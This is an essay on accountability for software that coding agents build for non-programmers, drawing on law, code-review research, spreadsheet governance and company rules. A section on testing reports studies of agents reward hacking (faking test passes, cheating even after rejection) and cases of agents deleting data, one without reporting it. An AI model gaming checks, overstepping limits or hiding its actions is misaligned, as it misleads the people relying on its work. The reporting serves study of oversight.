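It is also unclear whether the method produces better software. Most of the interviewees, all of whom had at least a year's experience of software development, thought it made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this from improvements in the models. Agents also strayed from the specifications while coding. One team reported on Reddit that after months of using the method, at two to three times the usage cost and about twice the time, it could not show that the code had improved. Agarwal and colleagues suggest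 that the benefit may come mainly from making developers work out what they want. If so, the method would help the clinic manager with her clinic's rules but do little for rules she has never heard of.

However, a written specification would be useful after something went wrong. Deng and colleagues had to infer what users had asked for from whatever traces remained. With a dated document, a manager, insurer or court could see whether the instruction was wrong, missing or ignored, and ask the right person to explain.

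### The contractor's duty to warn

People who hire a building contractor also give instructions about work they do not understand. English courts have had to decide who pays when those instructions are bad, and for a time their answer was roughly that the customer does. SCL's *Is There a Duty to Warn?* (2003), written for a society of technology lawyers, describes *Lynch v Thorne*, in which the contract specified a house with a south wall of solid brick, nine inches thick. The contractor built the wall exactly as specified, with good materials and workmanship, but damp came through it and made part of the house uninhabitable. The Court of Appeal held that the contractor had promised only to follow the plan, so he was not liable.

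The leading modern case, *Plant Construction v Clive Adams*, had a different outcome. A representative of Ford told a subcontractor, JMH, how to prop up a roof during building work. The design was obviously dangerous. JMH said so but followed the instructions, and the roof collapsed. JMH was not responsible for the design, because its contract required it to obey such instructions, but the Court of Appeal held that a contractor's ordinary duty of skill and care included warning of the danger it had seen. According to the law firm CMS's *Is there a duty to warn*, JMH's protests had been too mild, and as a last resort it should have refused to do the work. CMS's *Contractor's duty to warn restated* reports that the trial judge had put JMH's share of the damages at 20%, with most of the responsibility falling on the main contractor (Plant) and its consulting engineer.

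Such a duty exists because one party knows more than the other. Hardwicke Chambers' *The Structural Engineer’s Professional Duty to Warn and Goldswain v Beltec Ltd* (2016) explains that professionals must sometimes go beyond the contract and warn people about risks that the professionals can see through their expertise but those people may not be aware of. The 90 runs in which an agent recognised a risk and shipped the flaw look a lot like JMH's conduct. Where the agent's only warning was a comment in code that the client would never read, the agent did less than JMH.

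A missing instruction is a harder case, because the contractor may not have noticed anything. The Court of Appeal left open what happens when a contractor should have seen the danger but did not. Fenwick Elliott's *Cleightonhills v Bembridge Marine Ltd & Others* reports a later case in which a party might be expected to notice an obvious error, such as a missing beam, but not to work out the designer's unexpressed assumptions. A site that holds patients' records and never checks who is asking for them seems closer to the missing beam. The clinic's opening hours, if the manager forgot to mention them, would be an unexpressed assumption.

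The duty to warn also depends on who else is advising the client. In a dispute over a book warehouse for Oxford University Press, the judge found that the contractor had no duty to warn about the design, because the client had hired expert architects and was not relying on the contractor's knowledge. By the same reasoning, a professional programmer has a weaker claim to a warning from a coding agent than a clinic manager who has nobody else to ask.

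This is an argument about fairness and would not by itself win a case against a tool maker. An agent cannot owe a duty, and whether its maker does depends partly on what the maker has promised. English courts also confine the duty to warn to the agreed scope of work and are likely to require actual danger, according to CMS's *TCC guidance on contractual duties to warn*. A leak of email addresses might not meet that requirement. The law elsewhere sometimes favours whoever followed instructions, and EU product liability rules give component makers such a defence. But *Plant* shows that responsibility can be divided, whereas "garbage in, garbage out" assigns all of it to the person who gave the instructions.

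### What the clinic manager could have asked for

The clinic manager's knowledge was uneven, and her instructions look different when sorted by what she could have known:

- *What she asked for:* a site where patients book appointments, which holds their records and sends them their exercise plans.
- *What she could have known to ask for:* only the patient and the clinic's staff may open a record. A plan must reach the right patient even if two patients have the same name. Anyone who runs a clinic works with rules like these every day.
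- *What only a specialist would know:* the server must check every request, because hiding a record on the page does not stop someone from asking the server for it directly. Stored passwords need scrambling so that a thief can't read them, and secret keys and backups must stay out of public files. Someone has to keep the outside packages up to date.

In the case of the leaked records, she left out a rule that she knew. The omission was small, because no competent programmer would take her silence as permission to show patients' records to strangers. Stating the rule would probably have helped, but the agent could have applied it only to the page and left the server open, and the preview would still have looked right. Securing the server was the most important part of the requirement, and she had no reason to know it was needed.

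Sending the exercise plan to the wrong patient has less to do with specialist knowledge. She asked for a site that sends patients *their* plans, which already means that each patient should get the right one, so the agent carried out a sound instruction badly. But if the clinic had supplied a patient list that gave two people the same number, the injury would trace back to the clinic's own data.

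So her instructions explain little of what went wrong. If she made a serious mistake, it was probably publishing a site full of medical records later that afternoon, having tested it only in the preview.

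## Can the person who approves the software judge it?

The clinic manager approved the site by pressing the publish button. Her only evidence came from trying it in the preview. A programmer would normally have two other kinds. In *code review*, someone reads the code before release, preferably someone who did not write it. *Automated tests* are small programs that run the software with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

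### What reading and testing can show

A reviewer can find a defect that nobody suspected. A competent programmer who read the server code behind the clinic's records would probably see that it never checks who is requesting them. But reviewers miss things, and they get tired. According to the blog Entropic Thoughts, which draws on a 2010 book of software research, a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes, but only in the first hour of reviewing in a day and at a pace below about 50 lines per ten minutes.

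A computer can rerun tests after every change without tiring. The programmer Simon Willison argues that tests are no longer optional with coding agents, since an agent can write them in minutes and the effort involved is no longer an excuse to skip them. But a passing test shows only that the software gave the right result for the inputs someone chose. Suppose a test logs in to the clinic's site as a patient, opens her record and confirms that it is hers. The leaking site would pass, because it does show patients their own records. To expose the leak, someone would have to think of testing whether a stranger could open her record.

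Programmers can also measure how thorough their tests are. *Test coverage* is the share of the code that runs during testing, and it can be high even when the tests barely check the results. In *mutation testing*, a tool deliberately inserts errors into the code to see whether any test fails. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) describes how this method uncovered a vulnerability in a financial system called Arkis that attackers could have used to drain funds. The coverage figures had not revealed it. Mutation testing would help less with the clinic's leak, because it alters existing code and the leak comes from a check that nobody wrote.

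### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, consider organisations where agents write code, automated checks run on it and a person approves each change. They argue that approval can continue after anyone has stopped understanding what they approve. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both of the following:

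- *Authority*: the formal right to make the decision, whether or not the person understands it.
- *Capacity*: the ability, in the time available, to work out what the decision does and how it could go wrong, well enough to justify taking responsibility for it.

In their notation, for a decision D and any person or other entity E:

ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

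The argument depends on two rates. G is the number of decisions needing approval that the agents produce per hour, and H is the number that a person can properly verify per hour. Suppose a reviewer needs half an hour to understand a change, so H is 2. If the agents produce one change an hour, the reviewer can understand all of them. If ten agents each produce three an hour, G is 30 and the reviewer has two minutes for each change. They still have to approve or reject each one, so they look at whatever is quickest to read, usually a row of green ticks from the automated checks. When G is far above H, approval becomes a formality, but its record looks the same as that of a careful review, so the record can't show whether the reviewer understood the change.

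Romanchuk and Bondar add that more automated checks can make things worse, because each new check gives the reviewer another result to look at but no more time to read the code. If reviewers stop reading the code altogether, they also lose their familiarity with the system, and H falls further.

Romanchuk and Bondar give schematic examples but no data, and say their argument needs no measurements. They claim that understanding collapses suddenly once G passes some multiple of H, but they give no evidence that the decline is sudden rather than gradual. Part of their conclusion also follows from how they define verification, which excludes seeing the checks pass without understanding the change. Anyone who thinks that good enough tests count as verification will reject that definition.

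Romanchuk and Bondar are concerned with reviewers who could understand each change if they had more time. The clinic manager cannot read code at any speed, so her capacity to review it, H, is zero, and even one change exceeds it. Slowing the agents down, the first remedy Romanchuk and Bondar offer, would not help her.

Their second remedy is to make someone responsible for a whole batch of changes or a whole system, and the third is to let the automated system release software and treat the results as the organisation's liability. Both remedies settle who is held responsible, but neither makes anyone better able to prevent the harm. The manager, for example, already answers for the whole site, and that did not help her find the leak.

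### How long 8,254 lines take to read

The median application in Deng and colleagues' collection has 8,254 lines of code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews*, which reports on a 2006 study of reviewers at the network-equipment company Cisco, recommends reading fewer than 500 lines an hour, in portions of about 200 and never more than 400. According to Conley's summary of the same study, reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour found defects at a below-average rate in 87% of cases.

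Reading 8,254 lines takes 16.5 hours at 500 lines an hour, or 27.5 hours at 300 lines an hour. A reviewer with one good hour of attention a day would need 17 to 28 working days.

Nobody seems to have measured how long the agents spent writing these applications. Deng and colleagues could time only whole projects, including nights and breaks. The median project took about eight days, so a reviewer would have had to read for two to three hours a day to keep up, which is tiring but possible. Some builders finished within a day, but reading the code would take about two working days even at the faster rate. If the clinic's site were of median size and the agent had written it in four hours, the agent would have produced about 2,060 lines an hour, more than four times the recommended maximum reading rate.

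The calculation underestimates the reviewer's work because it assumes that they read each line only once. In interviews with Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, developers said they have to review the code again after each correction, since the agent may have changed other parts of it.

For one application, then, reading speed mainly affects the cost of a review. Someone who can read code could review the median application in a few weeks at most. The speed argument is much stronger for a firm with many agents working at once.

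### What people do when they supervise agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which time was not the main obstacle. The 36 participants, who all had at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python, were each given six short tasks. In each task, a coding agent wrote one function, and the participant could read it, run it, change it or ask the agent about it. Two of the six functions contained a *silent defect*, which the supplied checks did not catch. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic behaviour.

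Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In the other 43 they handed over faulty code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of silent defects fixed rose with skill, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than occasional ones.

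In 65 of the 71 tasks, people went beyond the compulsory checks, but often only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and didn't see what it meant.

These people reviewed one function at a time, so the volume of code cannot explain the result. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, they already lacked capacity at a very low G. A real application has far more code, which presumably makes the job harder. However, the researchers had planted the defects, and some were much harder to find than others. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in a billing task but only 8% in another.

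Someone who can't program could have caught the error in the billing task. The agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds, so anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance other than zero. Thinking of that test takes some knowledge of billing but no Python. In the same way, the clinic manager could have invented two patients with the same name and checked which one received the exercise plan. She could judge whether the site followed her clinic's rules as long as the result appeared on the screen, but she could not see the open server.

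Experienced developers take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. They identified four shortcuts in the way developers review an agent's finished work:

- They read the agent's plan and assume that it followed the plan.
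- They take passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trust the agent when they are working with something they don't know.

The last of these puts a professional in much the same position as the clinic manager. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted they were not a good judge of Go.

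Another participant, by contrast, approved nothing without reading and understanding it. The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The interviews describe habits in one part of the industry more than a year ago, and they can't show how often the shortcuts let defects through.

A more recent survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such habits are common. It covered 203 developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes accepted code they only partly understood because rewriting it would have taken too long, and 46% worried that they might have to answer for code they didn't fully understand or no longer saw as their own.

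The survey also covered the permissions that agents request while working, such as to run a command, open a file or connect to an outside service. These actions can do damage that code review misses because it leaves no trace in the finished code, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's live data. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

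Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who had not). The association remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers reported their own habits, the sample does not represent all developers, and approving a familiar, harmless action without close review may be sensible. Even so, the survey provides some of the evidence Romanchuk and Bondar lack, since it shows that many developers approve things they don't fully understand.

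### The case for not reading the code

Robert C. Martin, who wrote the well-known programming manual *Clean Code*, announced on 23 July 2026 that he no longer read any code his agents produced. He said that if he read it, he would lose the productivity they offered. He constrained the agents with measures including several kinds of tests, quality measurements, coverage and mutation testing, and had "very high confidence" in code that passed them all. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him comparing AI to a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Programmers don't read a compiler's output either, and Martin had learned to trust a properly constrained AI "within limits".

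In *Releasing AI-generated software*, the programmer Mark Seemann (2026) says his first reaction was to ask how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then realised that reading had never guaranteed correctness, since programmers misread their own code and reviewers miss defects. In his view, quick feedback on predictions that could turn out false makes software development a form of engineering, and tests can supply that feedback without anyone reading the code. He argues that a process run entirely by AI need only produce fewer defects than the human process it replaces. He sees no barrier to this in principle, but does not say that it has happened.

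This position has further support. Even the advanced programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed more than 40% of silent defects. When code changes, a person must read it again, whereas a test suite can rerun automatically. Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Quality* that quality now depends on the constraints people set around their agents, even when the agents make millions of changes a day. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues would accept code without reading it, provided that humans reviewed the tests and the tests covered everything the software should do.

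The approach could suit a non-programmer particularly well, because Martin's constraints included tests in Gherkin, a format for describing behaviour in nearly ordinary language. A test for the clinic might read: "Given that Anna has logged in, when she asks for another patient's record, then the site refuses." The manager can judge that sentence even though she can't judge the server code.

But Martin says in an August post that controlling the agents takes hard, focused work and all his engineering skill, "even though I barely look at the code" (quoted in Goldsmith, *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, 2026). Seemann notes that by October Martin had backed away from using the harness, the software that holds the agents to these constraints. Seemann gives no details, so it's unclear whether the constraints had let defects through or had just become more trouble than they were worth.

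### Choosing the tests, and cheating on them

Someone has to choose the tests. Seemann acknowledges that the most common mistake in test-driven development, where programmers write the tests before the code, is omitting a test. Martin can draw on a career in software to decide what to test, but a builder who didn't know to ask for a safeguard is unlikely to ask for a test of it. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, over half the vulnerabilities came from security requirements that the user had not stated. The comparison with a compiler also fails here, because a compiler starts from source code that already fixes what the program does, while a request for a booking site leaves most of that open. The same prompt can produce safe code on one run and unsafe code on the next.

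Even a well-chosen test is useful only if the agent passes it honestly. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI satisfies the measure of success without doing the job properly. The AI safety firm Gray Swan measured this in 20 models as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the firm ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

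The variation between models matters more than the highest or lowest rate, because a builder who relies on tests is also relying on the model behind the agent, and on some platforms the tool maker chooses that model. Knowing which company made the model doesn't help much either, since Gray Swan found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The scenarios also cover misconduct other than faking tests, so these figures aren't rates of faked tests in everyday use. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

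*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a closer match to Martin's set-up. When the instructions told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. A builder who publishes whatever passes sets the agent much the same condition.

A programmer can guard against this by keeping some tests where the agent can't see or change them, or by reading the few lines that matter. If a failing test suddenly passes, the clinic manager can't tell whether the agent fixed the site or weakened the test. The plain-language sentence about Anna doesn't solve this by itself, because the agent also writes the code that turns the sentence into a test. The manager can at least log in as Anna and check whether the site does what the sentence says.

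### A second AI as reviewer

Another AI may be able to review code that the builder can't. Only 12% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they used another AI tool for this, but the audit of 200 applications shows that it can work well. AI agents did nearly all of the searching for flaws and tried to exploit the suspected ones on the live sites, using harmless requests. The researchers confirmed about 92% of the flaws that remained after this check.

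The audits were also quick. All four audits of an application took an average of about 39 minutes of computing time in total, while a person would need at least 16 hours to read the median application. Deng and colleagues ran the audits with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are no longer close to the best models, and gave them security instructions that anyone can obtain.

This seems to conflict with their finding that asking an agent to review its own changes barely reduced the number of flaws. The likely explanation is that the builder's agent got a general prompt, whereas the auditors were separate agents with detailed instructions about what to look for. Dissanayake and colleagues saw the same weakness in general prompts when participants asked the agent to "check" its code without naming a risk. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two agents the same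 prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement gives some protection against a random error, but much less against an omission in the prompt, since both agents would be working from it.

For a non-programmer, the most useful part of the audit may be the attempted attack. A report of "broken access control" would mean little to the clinic manager. She would understand the danger if the reviewing agent showed her a made-up patient's record that it had opened without logging in. She could then partly judge the repair by asking for the same demonstration again.

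The manager would still depend on the AI to find the problems, and she would have to repeat the audit after repairs, because agents sometimes fix an error by removing a safeguard. An AI looking for security flaws also might not notice that exercise plans were going to the wrong people unless she told it how her clinic matches plans to patients.

A reviewer also has to be able to stop the release. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, so a rejection that is only recorded isn't much of a deterrent.

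### A hired expert

A security expert could read the clinic's code and would know which questions to ask. At an assumed fee of $100 an hour, reading the median application at the faster rate would cost about $1,650, which is a lot to someone paying $20 a month for the tool that wrote it. But the expert could start with a list of suspected flaws found by AI. The AI auditors in the study by Deng and colleagues left an average of between six and seven per application for a person to check. The expert could then spend most of the time confirming those findings, looking for what the AI had missed and checking the repairs.

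A strict reading of Romanchuk and Bondar seems too demanding, because even this arrangement could then count as a responsibility vacuum, since the manager has the authority and the expert has the capacity, but neither has both. People who commission a house approve it without being able to check the steelwork, relying on an engineer who can, and we wouldn't normally say that nobody is responsible for that decision. The important questions are whether the expert looked at the right thing and whether an objection would actually delay the release.

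The expert's opinion covers only the version they examined, and the manager can have the agent change the site the same evening. The expert also won't know that the clinic has two patients called Anna Smith unless the manager mentions it. The manager would still have to test whether the site follows the clinic's own rules, preferably with invented patients and before any real records went onto it.

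## When staff or managers build software, who in the organisation answers for it?

People who cannot program have been making software for their employers since the 1980s, mostly as spreadsheets. Other people act on the results, and usually nobody in the IT department has read the formulas. Banks and insurers have been trying for about twenty years to settle who answers for these spreadsheets. Their experience is the closest precedent for firms whose staff now build applications with coding agents.

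### How often spreadsheets are wrong

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that in 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets with errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. Professional programmers do only slightly better, with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines across large collections of code inspections.

A few per cent sounds tolerable until the cells start to depend on each other. If each cell has a probability *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a result drawing on *n* cells has at least one error behind it is

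1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If each cell has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, a result that draws on 25 cells has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, and one that draws on 100 has a 98% chance. This roughly matches what inspectors have found in spreadsheets in real use. They spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets and found errors in 94% of them.

That figure measures something different from the 91% of applications in which Deng and colleagues found a vulnerability, although the two numbers are similar. Many spreadsheet errors are trivial. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that significant errors are very widespread but that "show stopper" errors occur in only about 5% of spreadsheets.

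Experience seems to help less than one would hope. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) describes an experiment that found no significant difference in error rates between undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience and business students with at least 250 hours of it. But the experienced group had only 17 people, and their error rate was about half that of the others (1.1% of cells, against 2.1% and 2.2%), so the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit.

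The evidence that builders are overconfident is clearer. In another experiment, the typical builder estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% of the builders had made one. People usually check their work by seeing whether the results look reasonable, which Panko compares to treating a cold with whiskey. The clinic manager did much the same when she tried her site in the preview. Inspecting every cell works better, but people working alone still find only about 60% of the errors.

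### Six billion dollars and 15,861 missing cases

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank tracked the danger using value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose. Treasury & Risk (2013) reports that an error in a spreadsheet formula made this estimate too low. The error made a very risky position look safer than it was, though the bank's investigators gave the spreadsheet only part of the blame.

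Several people might have answered for that formula. The bank's report, as quoted by Calleam, found that the person in charge of developing the model had never developed one of its kind before and had too few resources. A risk committee approved the model anyway, according to CFO magazine. An internal group that reviewed it called the spreadsheet calculations "error prone", but the bank went on using the spreadsheet and never upgraded its systems to automate the calculations.

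*Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the other failure. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, files containing 15,861 positive COVID-19 tests in England failed to reach the system that contact tracers used. A spreadsheet had run out of rows, according to a summary by Johns Hopkins, and tracers could not promptly warn an estimated 48,000 close contacts. This could happen without anyone typing a wrong formula. The process apparently had no alarm for a full spreadsheet. Such an alarm is an unstated requirement, much like the access check missing at the clinic.

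Researchers disagree about the harm. Fetzer and Graeber (2021), in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, compared areas that the error happened to hit much harder with other areas, and concluded that it led to more illness and death. They estimated that proper tracing of a case was associated with 63% fewer later infections and 66% fewer deaths over six weeks. Findlater and colleagues followed individual patients and the contacts they named, and found some extra spread outside households but no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths. Their method misses anyone a patient didn't name, while a comparison of areas can pick up other differences between them. The toll is therefore still uncertain.

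### What finance did about it

Financial firms use the term *end-user computing* for any application that staff make or run without the IT department's support. Two firms' accounts of trying to control it are especially detailed, and in both cases auditors or regulators prompted the effort. *Controlling End User Computing Applications* (Chambers and Hamill, 2008) describes a mid-sized international bank whose external auditors had remarked on its dependence on complex spreadsheets. *Defining and Adopting an EUC Policy* (Turner, 2019) describes Wesleyan, a British insurer with about 1,500 staff. Wesleyan first updated its policy because of Solvency II, the EU's financial rules for insurers, and rolled out a stronger version in 2018.

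The controls at such firms have four main parts:

1. *An inventory.* Managers list the applications that their departments depend on.
2. *A named owner.* One manager answers for each application and, at Wesleyan, confirms every year that it is still in use and fit for its purpose.
3. *A risk tier.* The firm sorts applications by how much damage an error could do and how likely one is.
4. *An independent check.* Someone other than the builder examines the applications in the highest tier.

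At Wesleyan, the people who know an application give it a score from 1 to 3 for complexity and another for importance. They then answer mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone has tested it, whether it has a backup and whether a second person could repair it. A form turns the answers into a colour. Blue means no action is needed, green calls for an annual review, amber calls for a repair within about three months, and red calls for a repair within a month or before the next use, whichever is later.

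The independent check varies more. *Governance of Spreadsheets through Spreadsheet Change Reviews* (2012) proposes that colleagues review most spreadsheets, with a closer, tool-based evaluation for the critical ones. Wesleyan's solvency-reporting team keeps a page in every spreadsheet to record who did the work and who checked it. A small program confirms that staff have filled in these pages, but not that the checker looked at the work.

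### Did the controls work?

Wesleyan found an unsupported database from 2003 that handled a substantial amount of business. A tip-off also led the firm to a cluster of spreadsheets that supported some very old IT systems. The only person who could maintain the spreadsheets was leaving within a month, so the firm quickly trained a replacement. By May 2019, better controls had moved some applications from red to amber or green.

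Neither Turner nor Chambers and Hamill counted errors before and after, so it is unclear whether the spreadsheets contained fewer of them. Wesleyan says it had not had any problems with its spreadsheets before, so it had no record of losses to improve on. The paperwork and precautions did improve, which is worth something, although a well-documented spreadsheet can still be wrong.

The ratings also depended on what owners chose to report. In 81% of the first returns at Wesleyan, managers reported negligible risk, and the firm took no further action for the time being, "unless they get caught out", as Turner puts it. Resistance was strongest where the policy required an entry in the risk register, because internal auditors would see it. Organisations that ask staff to declare the software they have built should expect similar reporting and resistance.

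Under Wesleyan's colour scheme, an application could be red only if its failure could lose Wesleyan business or money or break the law. If the worst result was a poor outcome for customers, the highest possible rating was amber. This shows that the scheme was mainly designed to prevent Wesleyan's own losses, which matters for the clinic. A serious injury there would presumably raise legal problems too, so an application that could cause one might still be rated red.

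The bank's project ended early. Managers formally owned the risk, but few felt responsible, because they thought their applications were well controlled or unimportant. Several highly critical applications were not on any list, because no one felt they owned them. Only five of the more than 70 regular spreadsheet users who came to the bank's training had ever taken a course. The steering committee agreed that bus drivers should need a stricter licence than car drivers, but was uncomfortable certifying people who ran critical spreadsheets.

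Then the bank's leadership changed and support for a central effort disappeared. Neither the IT department nor the operational risk department would take charge. Chambers and Hamill concluded that the main problem had been getting the organisation to agree on who did what, although finding the spreadsheets and reducing their risks was also difficult.

These controls should carry over to coding agents, but finding the software is a serious problem. A firm can scan its own file store for spreadsheets, although Turner judged that impractical with several million files. Such a scan won't find an application that an employee publishes on Lovable, because it sits on another company's servers. A register that builders can update themselves seems a better option. *A Practical Approach to Managing Spreadsheet Risk in a Global Business* (2010) describes a global firm whose inventories kept going out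 of date because the people maintaining them weren't the ones using the spreadsheets. Results improved considerably once owners could register applications online, supported by training and monitoring.

### Current rules for AI-written code

Amazon is the most cited example of a company that makes senior engineers answer for AI-assisted changes, but whether it has such a rule is disputed. In March 2026 its shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one of which locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a Financial Times report about an internal email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible. Junior and mid-level engineers would reportedly need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon has publicly called reports of new approval requirements false, and says that only one of the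 incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code.

Other reporting makes it likely that Amazon tightened some controls. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. The Financial Times also saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting about the failures. The first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but the reference was deleted before the meeting. None of this confirms the sign-off rule, so people who cite the rule as Amazon's policy should mention the denial.

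Amazon's account of the one incident is that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with that account. But it also, reasonably, faults its own systems for letting one user's error spread so far. After a smaller disruption at its cloud division in December 2025, Amazon again blamed a user's mistake, this time wrongly set access controls, rather than its AI coding tool, GeekWire reports.

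Open-source projects publish their rules, which leaves less room for dispute about who is accountable. The documentation for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. A human must review what the AI wrote, add the line and take full responsibility for the contribution. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read AI-written code before asking others to review it, and to be able to answer questions about it.

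Such rules make people answer only for code they can explain, which excludes most of Lovable's customers. The clinic manager could not honestly submit a change to LLVM either. The rules work because a maintainer can reject a change and the project carries on without it. A business that wants a booking site by Friday is less willing to reject one because its builder can't explain the code.

Professional developers seem to accept that humans remain accountable for work done by coding agents. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied four prominent early users of coding agents and then surveyed developers in 2026. They found that agents had taken on much more of the work, but accountability remained with humans. The study is exploratory, and they do not claim that it represents developers in general.

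Much of the advice for staff who can't program is still opinion. ShanShan Pa, who heads AI and data governance at the technology company GlobalLogic, describes demonstrations that colleagues suddenly want to launch the following week in a piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Pa recommends that firms scan and test all AI-generated code and have a human review it. At the very least, Pa recommends that they label such features "experimental" and keep them internal.

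Pa's own experiment shows the limits of the first recommendation. When Pa had an AI remove the payment feature from a test application, it removed only the visible part and left the secret keys to the payment service in place. Pa had to ask specifically for the keys to be removed, then read the code to check that they were. A reviewer who can't read code could not have done that check. Keeping an application internal, however, takes no programming skill and would have prevented most of the exposures that the security firm Red Access found.

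### Who should answer: four candidates

Suppose a sales manager asks an assistant to build a customer database with a coding agent. An engineer approves it, and the IT department runs it. If the database leaks, the firm could ask any of the four to explain.

Holding the assistant accountable as the builder encourages care over the things a builder controls, such as describing the job properly and testing the result with awkward data, but it doesn't help with defects the builder cannot see. It also gives the builder a reason to keep quiet about the tool, since nobody can blame you for software they don't know you made. Wesleyan's managers already disliked exposing weak spreadsheets to the auditors, and a junior employee has more to fear than they did. Builders also leave, and the spreadsheets whose only maintainer was about to go would have been left with nobody able to explain them.

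The sales manager is in a stronger position, because a manager can postpone the launch, pay for a review or decide that the database shouldn't hold customers' addresses at all. The manager also benefits if the tool succeeds, so making them answer for its failures discourages them from leaving the risk to others. The bank that Chambers and Hamill describe held managers accountable in this way, but they didn't recognise the danger and lacked the skills to reduce it. The arrangement fails completely if staff adopted the tool without the manager's knowledge, because the manager had no chance to weigh the risk.

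The main argument for holding the approving engineer accountable is that engineers can find the defect, and one who may have to explain a leak has a good reason to read the code. But the engineer did not decide to build this database, choose the agent or write the code, and will get little credit if it goes well. If the firm judges engineers only by what goes wrong, their safest response to every request is to refuse, and staff will then publish without asking. If it also judges them by how quickly they approve requests, they will approve software they haven't understood.

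It is fair to hold an engineer accountable for approving software only if they had time to examine it and could have stopped its release. Even then, they should answer only for what they agreed to check. An engineer who was asked to check security should not have to explain why the software calculates sales commissions wrongly.

The IT department is the best candidate to answer for limiting damage, because it runs the software. It can keep backups, watch for unusual access and shut the database down on a Sunday. It will still be there when the builder and the manager have changed jobs. Amazon's admission that its systems let an error spread too far is about this kind of responsibility. But the department can't protect a tool it doesn't know about, and if an outside company hosts the tool, the department may have nothing to run. It may also refuse the job, as the bank's IT department refused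 to become a central control function. If it were forced to take the job without staff or a budget, it would be named as responsible but unable to do the work.

Firms appear to have no settled answer. Aikido, a company that sells security software to developers, paid for a 2025 survey of 450 developers and security staff in Europe and the United States. The most common answer, given by about half, was that the security team would be to blame for a breach caused by AI-written code, even though that team may never have seen the code. Somewhat under half named the developer who had produced the code or the person who had merged it into the product. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. Aikido profits if buyers think the matter is confused and dangerous, and a hypothetical question doesn't show what firms do after a real breach.

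Of the four, the manager who ordered the software is the best person to hold accountable by default. The manager doesn't need to understand the code, but can get help from someone who does, and can decide not to release the software without that help. The builder should answer for declaring the software and describing it honestly, and the approving engineer should answer for the check. The IT department should answer for keeping the register and for the settings of the company's accounts, for instance by switching on Lovable's option to block releases with unresolved critical findings. If staff build something that no manager knew about, the firm's leaders should have to explain whether they had given people a usable way to declare it.

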